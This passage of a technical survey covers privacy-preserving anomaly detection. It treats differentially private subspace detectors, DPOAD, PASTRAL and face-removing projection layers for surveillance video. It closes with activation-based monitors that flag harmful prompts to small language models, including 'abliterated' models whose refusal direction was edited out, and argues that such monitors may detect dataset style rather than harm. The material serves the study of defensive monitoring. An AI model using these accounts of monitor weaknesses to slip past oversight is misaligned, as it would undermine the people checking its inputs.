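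Because this change is limited, a fixed amount of noise can hide it. The builder draws random numbers from a bell curve for the diagonal of a matrix E and the entries above it, copies the latter below the diagonal to make E symmetric, and finds the principal components of AᵀA + E. The standard deviation of the noise is:

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Here δ is part of a weaker form of the guarantee, Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ. It is normally tiny, but not everyone accepts it. *Retraction for Symmetric Matrix Perturbation for Differentially-Private Principal Component Analysis, ICASSP 2016* (2017), which concerns an attempt to do without δ, says that a "failure probability" can conflict with organisations' policies, which lawyers often drive.

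The noise does more damage as the number of measurements grows. In a matrix for d measurements, it can add or remove about 2σ√d in the direction where it is largest. With ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, σ is 10.6. The noise in that direction is then about 150 for 49 measurements, the number of links in Sprint's European network, and about 1,000 for the 2,208 measurements that Geant's flows required.

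To find the normal subspace, the builder needs a clear gap between the eigenvalues of AᵀA for the last direction kept and the first one discarded. The gap grows in proportion to the number of records. If each record adds 0.05 to it on average, the gap exceeds the noise after about 3,000 records in the smaller case and 20,000 in the larger. Reducing the subspace error to roughly six degrees would take about ten times as many records.

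The noise harms small groups most. With 49 measurements, the noise alone can create a spurious direction with a strength of 150. If 100 people share a habit that has its own direction, they add at most 100 to that direction's strength, so it may well stay out of the normal subspace. Private fitting can therefore cause more alerts about minorities while protecting their training records.

### Sending only a score

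Kurt and colleagues keep training and scoring on the machines that hold the data. Each machine stores a history of anomaly-free samples, fits a normal subspace to them and records the size of their residuals. For a new sample, the score is the share of past residuals that were larger than the new one. If 3 in 1,000 were larger, the score is 0.003, so a low score indicates an anomaly. The machine adds noise to the score, encrypts it and sends this single number to the network operator. The operator can decrypt only an aggregate for the whole network, and an algorithm then accumulates evidence over time that the network has changed.

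This method comes close to alerting overseers without showing them the underlying data. In tests on a real network of connected devices, it offered a good trade-off between privacy and quick detection of flooding attacks and spam. The encryption keys go to a separate auxiliary machine. If the operator colluded with whoever ran that machine, they would recover only each monitored machine's noisy scores. But the aggregate does not show which machine caused an alert, and an intruder on one machine changes the aggregate far less than an attack on many.

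Similar limits apply when people add noise to the data itself. In *Differentially Private Outlier Detection in Correlated Data*, Degue, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues have households add noise to their daily electricity readings before sharing them. The power company then computes the Mahalanobis distance of the whole neighbourhood's readings from their usual pattern. The privacy guarantee hides any change in one household's reading up to a chosen size, so it also obscures a fault of that size in a single household.

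### Protecting only normal records

Asif and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee, sensitive privacy, to allow accurate detection. They apply it to a common definition of an anomaly, a record with few others close to it. Suppose a record is normal if it has at least six neighbours, meaning other records within a certain distance. For a record with 40 neighbours, the answer to "is this an anomaly in the log?" is no, whether or not the log contains it. For a record with no neighbours, the answer is yes if the log contains it and no otherwise. Hiding a record's presence therefore conflicts with answering correctly only when the record is anomalous.

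Sensitive privacy keeps the e^ε guarantee only for records that are normal, or that would become normal after at most k changes to the data. Suppose a record needs six neighbours to be normal, and k = 3. A record with four neighbours is still protected, because it is only two short. A record with one neighbour is five short, so an observer may learn that it is in the log. The margin k keeps somebody near the boundary from losing protection as soon as one similar person leaves.

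Asif and colleagues report high accuracy on a range of data sets. They also describe a procedure that converts an inaccurate differentially private detector into a more accurate sensitively private one, though they consider it mostly of theoretical importance. *Identifying Anomalies while Preserving Privacy* (Asif, Vaidya and Papakonstantinou, 2021) goes further and says that existing definitions of privacy do not allow good accuracy in outlier analysis. That seems right when the detector judges protected records against each other, but too broad when it has separate training data. *A Guide for Private Outlier Analysis* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2020) sensibly advises analysts to specify their problem exactly before choosing a method.

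### When the owner cannot tell which records are normal

An organisation that outsources detection usually doesn't know which records are anomalous, so it cannot decide which to protect. If it protects them all, the analyst cannot find the anomalies. Mohammady and colleagues built DPOAD, a two-phase system, to solve this circular problem.

In the learning phase, the owner groups its records into categories and counts how many fall into each category in each period. It adds enough noise to the counts to protect almost any record, then sends them to the analyst. The noisy counts are not good enough for detection, but after several rounds the analyst can estimate how the data are distributed. The analyst sends this estimate back to the owner.

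In the prediction phase, the owner uses the estimate to convert each new count into an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual counts. The owner then adds noise about as large as the differences between ordinary scores. This blurs ordinary records together but is too little to hide the extreme ones. The owner converts the noisy scores back into artificial counts, and the analyst searches these for anomalies and updates the estimate.

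Mohammady and colleagues tested DPOAD on four data sets, including simulated connections to a military network. The table gives their results on the network data at ε = 1. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the detection rate. Laplace noise, the standard method, is scaled to the largest change that one record could cause. Pain-Free uses the method from DPOAD's learning phase throughout.

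| Method | Precision, round 1 | Precision, round 6 | Recall, round 1 | Recall, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Pain-Free | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| DPOAD | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

These figures compare each method with the same detector run without noise, not with a list of real attacks. After six rounds, DPOAD recovered two thirds of the alerts that the analyst would have raised from the raw data, a large improvement on the other methods. The analyst learns from logs that include anomalies, so DPOAD is not a normal-only detector.

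The guarantee is also weaker than ordinary differential privacy. It holds with probability at least 1 − γ over randomly drawn pairs of data sets, and γ was 0.05 in this test. Each round covers new records, but the same employee may appear in every round. Six rounds at ε = 1 could then add up to ε = 6, which allows one employee's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 400. The scheme also assumes an honest analyst. A dishonest one could return a false estimate that makes the owner treat a chosen person's behaviour as anomalous and reduce the noise that protects it.

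### Is it fair to protect only typical people?

Mohammady acknowledges that the method "sacrifices the privacy of anomalous records". This can reasonably be defended, because an alert cannot identify anyone without some loss of privacy, and under sensitive privacy everybody else keeps a guarantee. People who lose the guarantee may not have their whole record exposed, since an observer may learn only that an anomalous record exists.

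The main objection is that most anomalous people have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example, where only one alert in 11,000 was genuine, a rule that protected only unflagged interactions would leave many innocent ones unprotected, and these would make up nearly all the interactions that lost protection. Whether people keep their protection also depends on what others do. If six colleagues share an employee's working habits, the employee is normal, but if all six leave, the same habits become anomalous and even a margin of three no longer protects the employee.

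*Data-Driven Automated Cardiac Health Management with Robust Edge Analytics and De-Risking*, a paper on heart data, draws the opposite conclusion about who needs protection. It proposes disguising unique information more strongly than information many patients share, because an attacker learns much more from a rare value than from a common one. This makes sense for publishing medical data, where nobody needs to pick out the unusual patient, but it would defeat a security detector.

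Protecting only normal records seems defensible when the measurements, such as failed logins or the volume of data leaving a server, are closely connected to the harm. It is much harder to justify when a record may be unusual because of a person's disability, religion or minority language. Sensitive privacy and DPOAD both define anomalies by statistics alone, so neither distinguishes between these cases, and the organisation has to do so when it chooses what to measure.

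### PASTRAL: adding noise to command lines

In *PASTRAL*, Ji, Erdemir and colleagues at Amazon Web Services add noise to every record before it leaves the customer's computer, to try to avoid choosing whom to protect. They look for suspicious command lines, the text instructions that users and programs give to an operating system. These often contain file paths, passwords and access keys, and customers may not want a security provider to read them even after an alert.

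The customer's computer turns each script into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, one for its content and one for its structure. CodeBERT, a language model trained on programming languages, produces the 768 numbers for content. The other 100 numbers describe the syntax tree, which records how the parts of each command fit together. The computer then scales the embeddings to length 1, adds noise and sends them to the provider.

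The provider's detector is a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the content embedding and then rebuilds it using the syntax embedding. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt embeddings, divided by 768. This score resembles the residual of a subspace detector, except that the network can learn curved patterns as well as flat ones.

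Ji and colleagues trained PASTRAL's detector only on benign data, using 72,986 scripts and 3,112 commands, and kept malicious examples for testing. When comparing language models, they trained classifiers on both benign and malicious examples, so those results provide little evidence about normal-only detection. The benign examples came from clean virtual machines, popular code repositories and a honeypot (a decoy system that attracts attackers), so they may not represent the ordinary work of Amazon's customers very well.

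On the scripts test, PASTRAL caught 91.5% of malicious cases with a false positive rate of 0.49%. An earlier detector based on a language model caught 72.6%, with a false positive rate of 4.2%. PASTRAL also flagged 148 of 149 malicious scripts that the 65 scanners on VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, had missed. This supports training only on normal behaviour as a way to catch new attacks. But half the test scripts were malicious. If only one in 10,000 were, at the same rates, only about one alert in 55 would be genuine. On two public collections of malicious commands, PASTRAL had no false positives, but these tests included only 267 and 322 benign commands, too few to rule out a rate of nearly 1%.

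Ji and colleagues do not state how much noise the main tests used, and they report no result explicitly without noise. The baseline in their noise experiment has an AUROC of 0.99, but it already includes noise with σ = 0.668. They report the following results for other settings:

| ε | δ | Noise, σ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.703 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.853 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.7 | 1.346 | 0.97 |
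| 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.615 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.805 | 0.90 |

None of these settings provides a formal privacy guarantee, because δ is too large. *Multi-Task Federated Split Learning Across Multi-Modal Data with Privacy Preservation* describes δ as a small probability that the strict guarantee may fail, but here it is at least one half. Under Ji and colleagues' own theorem, sending two embeddings slightly more than doubles δ, so the total exceeds 1 in every row. When δ is 1 or more, the differential privacy inequality holds for any system, even one that sends the commands unchanged.

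The reported accuracy figures also seem too high for the method described. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. Even if both embeddings of every malicious script pointed in exactly the opposite direction from those of every benign script, the AUROC could be at most Φ(2/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. That limit is 0.87 at σ = 1.805 and 0.93 at σ = 1.346, but the reported values are 0.90 and 0.97. The experiment probably scaled the embeddings or the noise differently from the description.

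Suppose instead that δ were one in a million for each embedding, with ε = 0.75. Ji and colleagues' experiment assumes that changing a script moves an embedding by at most 1, although their theory correctly allows for 2. With the correct value, σ would be about 14, and the best possible AUROC would fall to 0.56, barely above chance. Like other differentially private detectors, PASTRAL is meant to protect the same record it scores, and training only on normal behaviour doesn't resolve that conflict.

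The noise may still make it harder to recover a password from an embedding, but Ji and colleagues don't report trying to recover one. The noise would protect a frequently repeated script less well, since averaging 100 noisy copies reduces the noise to a tenth. The most concrete protection is that the provider never receives the command's text. Someone at the customer would have to read the command to investigate an alert, so employees gain little privacy from their employer.

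### Turning the detector on the analyst

Anomaly detection can also protect data by monitoring the people who search it. In *Privacy Interpretation of Behavioural-based Anomaly Detection Approaches*, Khan, Foley and O'Sullivan (2020) built a profile of normal database queries from past logs and flagged analysts whose queries departed from it. Unlike differential privacy, this method adds no noise to the answers and sets no fixed limit on the number of queries.

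Two kinds of profile each caught 13 of 15 artificial privacy violations in a test on hospital data. The group-size profile records how few people normal queries single out for each combination of details, such as age and postcode, and flags any query that singles out fewer. The sequence profile records sequences of four normal queries, with placeholders instead of specific values, and flags any new sequence. The group-size profile caught a request for the diagnosis of anyone born in 1920 and living in Cork, which returned one person's heart disease. The sequence profile missed it because analysts often made queries of that form, and the placeholders hid the values that identified the person.

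But checking queries one at a time can miss attacks that combine several. In another example, the system blocks a request for salaries in Rennes because only one person in the table, Simon, lives there. The analyst instead requests all 14 salaries, then the 13 from other cities, and finds Simon's by comparing the lists. Both requests pass the group-size check. Khan and colleagues tested the sequence method on five attacks of this general kind against census data. Each attack used 7 to 17 queries, and the method flagged all five.

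The tests were small, and a program generated the normal queries for the census experiment from templates. Real analysts ask new questions all the time, and Khan and colleagues don't report how often the method would flag legitimate work. A patient analyst could also spread an attack over weeks or hide it among routine queries. But the monitoring covers only a small number of analysts, whom the organisation can tell in advance, rather than everyone in the database. An overseer can also review a suspicious sequence of queries without opening the records they returned.

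## Surveillance video: removing identity from the features

PASTRAL adds noise to a whole embedding, including the parts that help detection. A more selective approach is to find and delete only the part that identifies people. *Privacy-Aware Video Anomaly Detection through Orthogonal Subspace Projection* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to surveillance video, where a detector has to detect a fight or a fall but usually doesn't need to identify the people involved.

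Most of these detectors score features, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from short stretches of video. This network, called the backbone, has already been trained on another task. A common backbone, I3D, was trained to recognise human actions, but its features also carry information about faces. A camera that sends a server features instead of video may therefore still reveal people's identities.

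### How the layer removes faces

Wang and colleagues insert a projection layer between the backbone and the detector. The layer stores k perpendicular directions of length 1 as the columns of a matrix Q. It receives a feature vector f and passes on:

f′ = (I − QQᵀ)f = f − QQᵀf

QQᵀf is the part of f that lies along the k stored directions, so subtracting it leaves nothing along them in f′. If f is (3, 4, 2) and the only stored direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the layer subtracts (3, 4, 0) and outputs (0, 0, 2).

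To find the directions, a face detector first locates faces in the training videos. The backbone processes the cropped faces in the same way as the videos, and their average gives a face vector, f_face. Training then adjusts Q and the anomaly detector together to reduce:

L = L_det + λ_face (1 − cos(f_face, QQᵀf)) + λ_orth ||QᵀQ − I||²

L_det is the detector's ordinary training error. The second term shrinks as the removed part aligns more closely with the face vector, and applies only when a face is present. The third is meant to keep the directions perpendicular, and the two λs set the weights. After training, Q stays fixed and the system no longer needs the face detector. Four directions worked best on ShanghaiTech, a set of campus videos. Where faces were hard to find, the researchers made the face vector from photographs of 50 people in a public database. They also tested an unguided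 layer, which learns from the detection error alone and is meant to remove clutter and changes in lighting.

The formula resembles the residual score, but Wang and colleagues use it to remove a subspace that represents faces, and leave the scoring to a separate detector. A subspace detector removes the normal subspace, which represents ordinary variation, and then measures the length of what is left. This residual score does not protect identity in the same way, since an unusual face could add to the residual.

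### Detectors that learned from anomalies

The four detectors that they combined with the guided layer, RTFM, MGFN, TEVAD and EGO, are weakly supervised rather than normal-only. These detectors learn from whole videos labelled normal or abnormal, with no indication of when the anomaly happens. RTFM's developers, Tian, Pang and colleagues (2021), report in *Weakly-supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Robust Temporal Feature Magnitude Learning* that it reached an AUROC of 0.972 on ShanghaiTech, against 0.609 to 0.748 for detectors trained only on normal video. The comparison is not quite like for like, because ShanghaiTech was originally a benchmark for normal-only training and researchers moved some abnormal test videos into the training set to suit weakly supervised methods. According to the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the training videos in its Avenue dataset also show only normal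 situations.

Wang and colleagues quote a published AUROC of 0.705 on ShanghaiTech for MNAD, a detector trained only on normal video, but they don't add the layer to it. The layer would fit, but training might go wrong. RTFM trains on labelled anomalies, which discourages the layer from deleting any direction that separates fighting from walking. Training a detector to reconstruct normal video doesn't discourage this. The detector could reduce its error by letting the layer delete whatever is hardest to reconstruct, including directions in which a future anomaly would appear.

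### Detection accuracy before and after

Besides AUROC, Wang and colleagues use two measures of their own. Anomaly Retention Distance (ARD) measures how much the layer changes the overall distribution of anomaly scores, and 0 means no change. First-layer Privacy Decay (FPD) measures how accurately a simple classifier can tell whether a face is present from the features just after the first projection layer. They treat lower values of both as better. The table gives their results with the guided layer on ShanghaiTech and on UCF-Crime, a collection of 1,900 real surveillance videos.

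| Detector and data | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPD before | FPD after | ARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTFM, ShanghaiTech | 0.968 | 0.973 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| MGFN, ShanghaiTech | 0.753 | 0.837 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| TEVAD, ShanghaiTech | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EGO, ShanghaiTech | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| RTFM, UCF-Crime | 0.743 | 0.783 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
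| MGFN, UCF-Crime | 0.770 | 0.833 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| TEVAD, UCF-Crime | 0.849 | 0.850 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| EGO, UCF-Crime | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

AUROC also rose for all four detectors on Avenue and on Ped2, a small set of videos of a pedestrian walkway. On MSAD, whose makers had already blurred the faces, RTFM improved from 0.866 to 0.880. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original detectors had learned a misleading cue. On ShanghaiTech, faces appear in 38.2% of normal frames but only 12.5% of abnormal ones, so a detector might treat the absence of a face as a sign of an anomaly.

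That is plausible, but the larger gains start from weak baselines. RTFM scores 0.743 on UCF-Crime in Wang and colleagues' tests, whereas Tian and colleagues reported 0.843, which is higher even than the result with the layer. Such gaps are common. *Unmasking Performance Gaps* (Abdulaziz and Bondarev, 2025) obtained 0.802 for MGFN on the same data, although MGFN's developers had reported 0.870. Some of the improvement may also come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues tried 169 combinations of the two weights on each dataset for RTFM and MGFN.

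The smaller gains may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues compute Q by QR decomposition, which always produces perpendicular directions of length 1, so the third term in the loss should be zero and its weight should not matter. Yet changing that weight moved AUROC on Ped2 by as much as 0.008, more than any gain for TEVAD or EGO in the table. The results seem to show only that removing faces did little harm to detection.

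ARD doesn't depend on which frame received which score, so a low ARD doesn't show that detection still works. If a fight and an empty corridor swapped scores, ARD would still be 0.

### What FPD measures

FPD concerns whether a face is present, not whose it is. The low values are also hard to interpret. On ShanghaiTech, a classifier that always answered "no face" would be right at least 61.8% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.07 is far worse than guessing. *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker can reverse the answers of a yes-or-no classifier that is usually wrong. Doing so here would give an accuracy of 93%. Perhaps the researchers reused a classifier fitted to the original features, or calculated something other than accuracy.

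The results have other inconsistencies. RTFM's lowest FPD on ShanghaiTech, 0.01, came from a run with a listed face-guidance weight of zero, so guidance cannot explain it. On Avenue, RTFM's FPD was 0 both with face guidance and with a listed guidance weight of zero. A separate ShanghaiTech test found a smaller but more believable reduction, from 78.2% to 61.4%, which is about the score from always answering "no face". Guidance seems to help on the higher-resolution CHAD videos, where FPD was 0.78 with the unguided layer and 0.34 with the guided one.

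### Blurring, noise and other alternatives

Wang and colleagues compared the layer with four other ways of hiding faces: blurring them in the video, adding random noise to the features, compressing the features into fewer numbers (a feature bottleneck), and training the network to defeat a classifier that detects the sensitive information (adversarial training).

| Method | AUROC, ShanghaiTech | FPD, ShanghaiTech | AUROC, UCF-Crime | FPD, UCF-Crime |
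|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.968 | 0.42 | 0.845 | 0.48 |
| Blurred faces | 0.935 | 0.18 | 0.802 | 0.20 |
| Added noise | 0.958 | 0.34 | 0.831 | 0.39 |
| Feature bottleneck | 0.953 | 0.30 | 0.826 | 0.35 |
| Adversarial training | 0.959 | 0.33 | 0.834 | 0.36 |
| Unguided layer | 0.971 | 0.30 | 0.852 | 0.34 |
| Guided layer | 0.973 | 0.22 | 0.854 | 0.29 |

The guided layer had the best detection accuracy, but blurring had a lower FPD on these two datasets and on Avenue. (The unprotected FPD on ShanghaiTech is 0.42 here and 0.72 for RTFM in the earlier table, although the AUROC is the same.) Blurring may also reduce accuracy less than this comparison suggests. When Abdulaziz and Bondarev blurred whole bodies in UCF-Crime, AUROC fell by at most 0.018 across four weakly supervised detectors and rose slightly for one of them.

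One guided layer increased computation by about 2%. Two layers, which gave the FPD of 0.22 in the table, increased it by about 6%. In a separate test on RTFM, processing time rose from 7.0 to 7.5 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues do not report how much computation the alternatives need, so they have not shown that the guided layer needs less. Blurring requires detecting faces in every frame, but adversarial training probably adds no computation after training, because the builder can discard the opposing classifier.

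### When the same feature shows identity and anomaly

The layer can remove identity without weakening detection only if identity and anomalies shift the features in perpendicular directions. Wang and colleagues say they do, but this doesn't follow from the algebra, because any Q splits a feature vector into two perpendicular parts, whatever those parts represent. If an anomaly shifts the features by a vector a, at an angle θ to the removed subspace, the shift that remains has length ||a|| sin θ. At 90° all of it remains, but at 30° only half does, and a score based on squared length would keep only a quarter.

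As evidence, Wang and colleagues report little connection between whether a frame contains a face and whether it is abnormal. The mutual information between the two, which is zero when they are independent, was below 0.02 on ShanghaiTech and Avenue, and 0.12 on UCF-Crime, where some anomalies involve people at close range. These results support the assumption for the presence of faces, but they don't measure the angle between the identity and anomaly directions in the features.

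They also used the layer to remove gender, clothing and gait on ShanghaiTech. Of the three, only gait's removal reduced AUROC, from 0.838 to 0.832, as one would expect if movement helps to reveal anomalies. But "gait" here meant whether somebody was running, which does little to identify them. Running is a better clue to an anomaly, since ShanghaiTech University's *ShanghaiTech Campus dataset (Anomaly Detection)* lists chasing and brawling among the anomalies. "Clothing" meant warm or other colours. The experiment did not test whether the layer could hide a person's characteristic walk or a distinctive uniform.

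The face-guided layer deliberately keeps pose and motion, which can identify people, although Wang and colleagues call them non-identifying. Using only the positions of 25 body joints over time, Moon and colleagues' classifiers picked the right person out of 40 in 80% of cases, against 2.5% by chance, even from new camera angles. The data came from depth sensors and the classifiers had already seen all 40 people, so identifying people in ordinary surveillance footage would probably be harder. Clothing also remains recognisable after the face-guided layer is applied, with a classifier's accuracy falling only from 0.61 to 0.59.

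The conflict is more severe for disabled people. The UCSD pedestrian datasets, which include Ped2, label wheelchairs as abnormal, along with cars and bicycles. If a builder removes the features that distinguish a wheelchair user or someone with a limp, the detector may stop flagging that person but may also miss a fall, which changes posture and movement in similar ways. If the builder keeps those features, an alert can reveal the disability and, in a small building, who the person is. Collecting more examples of disabled people's ordinary movements would help the detector learn that those movements are normal, but it would also mean storing more video of these people.

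### What an attacker could recover

The layer permanently deletes the part of the features along its chosen directions, but an attacker may be able to infer identity from the rest. Suppose one person's features centre on (1, 1) and another's on (−1, −1). If the layer deletes the first coordinate, the second still separates them.

In the most relevant privacy test, Wang and colleagues fitted a linear map from the detector's features to those of ArcFace, a face-recognition network, and checked whether the closest match was the right person. With RTFM on ShanghaiTech, accuracy fell from 99% to 1%. On Avenue it fell from 100% to 31%, which would still expose many people.

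The fall to 1% is surprisingly large if the layer removed only four directions, as in the best ShanghaiTech setting. RTFM's I3D features contain 2,048 numbers, and the average features of 40 people can differ along up to 39 directions, so removing four would leave at least 35. The guidance also uses an average of face features, which represents what faces have in common better than what distinguishes them. Other researchers should repeat this test with a new attacker trained on the projected features.

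A linear classifier is also a weak attacker, because it can miss differences that a simple non-linear step would reveal. If one person's remaining feature alternates between 2 and −2 while another's stays at 0, both average 0, and a linear classifier has trouble separating them. Squaring the feature separates them, giving 4 for the first person and 0 for the second. Wang and colleagues did train a small decoder to rebuild images from the features. They report that a figure, apparently the share of images with a recognisable face, fell from 98.0% for the original features to 45.3% after projection. If so, nearly half the images still had a recognisable face, which contradicts their claim that nobody can recover identity from the features. They report no test with a large non-linear network, or with an attacker who follows one person across many minutes of video.

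### What the guard sees

Wang and colleagues recommend running the backbone and the layer on the camera device and sending only the filtered features to a server. Raw video then never leaves the device, which protects it from a curious server operator or anyone who breaks into the server. If the layer runs on the server instead, the raw video is exposed before any filtering happens.

They do not describe what a guard sees after an alert. A guard cannot tell from a list of features whether two people are fighting or hugging, so the guard will probably open the original footage, which shows everyone's face. The layer does not alter that footage. If the device never releases it, the guard has only a score to act on. Abdulaziz and Bondarev similarly complain that methods that build privacy into the processing degrade the picture too much for visual monitoring.

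How often guards open footage depends on the false positive rate, which Wang and colleagues do not report. AUROC is a poor substitute. When Abdulaziz and Bondarev blacked out the people in UCF-Crime, the AUROC of one detector, BN-WVAD, rose from 0.836 to 0.845, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 48% to 99.65%.

Showing the guard a disguised version first looks more promising. Abdulaziz and Bondarev also replaced people with avatars, artificial body surfaces that show posture and action but hide the face and clothes. AUROC fell by at most 0.011, and the false alarm rate fell for all four detectors. The rate for one detector, UR-DMU, fell from 2.39% to 1.77%, which would reduce the flagged footage in 24 hours of normal video from about 34 minutes to 25. Blurring raised UR-DMU's rate to 6.11%, or about 88 minutes.

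A guard could watch the avatars and open the original video only if something seemed wrong. The software sometimes misses a person, leaving them undisguised, and a guard might recognise a colleague's walk. But the guard could still dismiss most false alarms without anyone seeing a face.

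## Harmful prompts: deviation of a language model's activations from safe ones

An avatar hides a person's face but still lets a guard see whether there is a fight. A written prompt is harder to disguise, because the words that show what someone wants from a language model often also reveal an illness, a debt or a quarrel at work. One alternative is to show the overseer only a score, which software computes from the model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes the prompt.

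### Reading activations

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to every vector, using the vectors of earlier tokens. Engineers call the running total the residual stream, which is unrelated to the residual of a subspace detector. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. Anyone who runs the model can copy this vector, called the last-token activation, at any layer.

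The model already computes these activations to answer a prompt, so a detector that uses them can run on the same machine and needs to send out only its score, not the prompt. Many such detectors are supervised. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for instance, describes a classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's last-token activations for prompts labelled harmful or benign. Two detectors from 2026, LatentBiopsy and Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, learn from safe prompts alone. Both come from security research, and LatentBiopsy's developer makes no claim about privacy.

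### LatentBiopsy: one angle

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, fits LatentBiopsy to 200 safe prompts from Alpaca-Cleaned, a public collection of instructions. For each prompt, he records the last-token activation f at one chosen layer. He then finds the first principal component of the 200 activations, a direction c of length 1, and measures the angle between c and the activation of any new prompt:

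θ = arccos(f · c / ||f||)

The angle ignores the length of f, which tends to grow from layer to layer. The last step fits a bell curve to the 200 safe angles, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and scores a prompt by how improbable its angle is:

s = −log p(θ) = (θ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²) + constant

In the chat version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, the angles of safe prompts average 67° with a standard deviation of 15°. Harmful prompts average 103°, about 2.3 standard deviations away. The score rises equally whether an angle is too large or too small.

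LatentBiopsy uses principal component analysis, but its score is not the residual score. If θ is the angle between an activation and the direction c, the share of the activation's squared length outside c is sin²θ. This share is 85% at the average safe angle in this model, so c captures only a small part of what safe prompts have in common. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average angle is 101° for safe prompts and 75° for harmful ones. The share outside c is then 96% for safe prompts and 94% for harmful ones, so a detector that flagged large residuals would be useless.

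Llorente-Saguer reports that harmful prompts lie farther from c than safe ones in the Qwen3.5 models and nearer in the Qwen2.5 models, but does not explain the difference. It may be only a matter of sign, because principal component analysis does not determine whether the direction is c or −c. Swapping them turns every angle θ into 180° − θ and leaves the score unchanged. In the Qwen3.5 chat model, the swap would turn 67° and 103° into 113° and 77°, the same order as in Qwen2.5.

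### What LatentBiopsy caught

The test covered six models with 0.5 or 0.8 billion parameters, three from each family. Each family included a base model, a model tuned to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" model, whose weights had been edited to remove the direction that produces refusals. The test prompts were 520 further instructions from Alpaca-Cleaned, 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, and 250 harmless but aggressive-sounding prompts from the XSTest collection.

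Llorente-Saguer does not report a false positive rate, but it can be calculated from his precision at a 90% detection rate because the safe and harmful sets were the same size. The last column of the table shows how much AUROC changed with the best choice of two to four components instead of one.

| Model | AUROC, harmful against ordinary | Precision at 90% detection | Implied false positive rate | Change with more components |
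|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base | 0.964 | 0.928 | 7% | −0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, chat | 0.950 | 0.899 | 10% | −0.049 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, abliterated | 0.952 | 0.899 | 10% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 0.959 | 0.902 | 10% | −0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruct | 0.942 | 0.875 | 13% | −0.063 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, abliterated | 0.937 | 0.882 | 12% | −0.037 |

A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for human review. The service in the earlier example, with 10 million interactions a day, would produce about a million false alerts daily. For the Qwen3.5 chat model, the bell curve predicts that about 3% of safe prompts would score above the threshold that detects 90% of harmful ones, but the reported precision implies 10%. An operator should therefore set the threshold using fresh safe prompts rather than the formula.

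LatentBiopsy worked about equally well on the abliterated models, so it doesn't depend on a model's ability to refuse. It adds under half a millisecond per prompt on a laptop's graphics processor. But Llorente-Saguer chose the layer by its performance on the harmful test prompts, so the training wasn't entirely free of harmful examples. He says this matters little, because AUROC differed by less than 0.08 between the best and worst layers.

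### Why one direction may suffice

LatentBiopsy worked best with one component in every model and at every layer, whereas network operators struggled to find the right number. Llorente-Saguer connects this to earlier research that found a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. But LatentBiopsy can't be using that direction, because it still works after the direction has been removed.

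A simpler explanation is that the harmful test prompts were very similar to each other. Their angles had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for safe prompts. One measurement is enough to separate a tight cluster from most of a broad one if the tight cluster lies away from the broad one's average. Measuring more directions mostly adds ordinary variation. The angle to the average safe activation, which needs no principal components, did slightly better than LatentBiopsy on two of the six models.

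### Harm, topic or style?

Llorente-Saguer thinks the tight cluster most likely arises because AdvBench's requests share a narrow sentence template. If so, LatentBiopsy may detect the template rather than the harm. He calls this the main limitation and proposes testing the method on more varied harmful prompts.

LatentBiopsy's score probably responds, at least in part, to how each collection's prompts were written. If the score measured harm, the XSTest prompts, which are harmless but sound harmful, should be the hardest to separate from the harmful prompts in AdvBench. They were easier to separate than ordinary instructions, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models. Aggressive vocabulary alone does little to raise the score, since the XSTest prompts scored slightly higher than ordinary instructions in two of the models and lower in the other four.

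Research on supervised detectors supports this suspicion. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify which of 17 datasets a prompt came from with 86% to 97% accuracy, depending on the layer and features. The directions that identified the dataset partly overlapped with those that indicated safety. Removing the dataset directions raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on one unfamiliar dataset and lowered it by 34 on another. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that classifiers trained on activations relied on trigger words and instruction patterns, and that counting short word sequences worked about as well. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a newer detector that transfers better to unfamiliar data, but does not claim that it detects true harmfulness.

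These three papers don't test normal-only detectors, which never learn a trigger word from harmful examples. But such detectors are probably more prone to respond to style, because nothing in their training indicates which departures from the safe prompts matter. A direct test would be to write harmless requests in AdvBench's template and harmful ones in the style of Alpaca-Cleaned, then see which group the detector scores higher.

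### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting: jumps between layers

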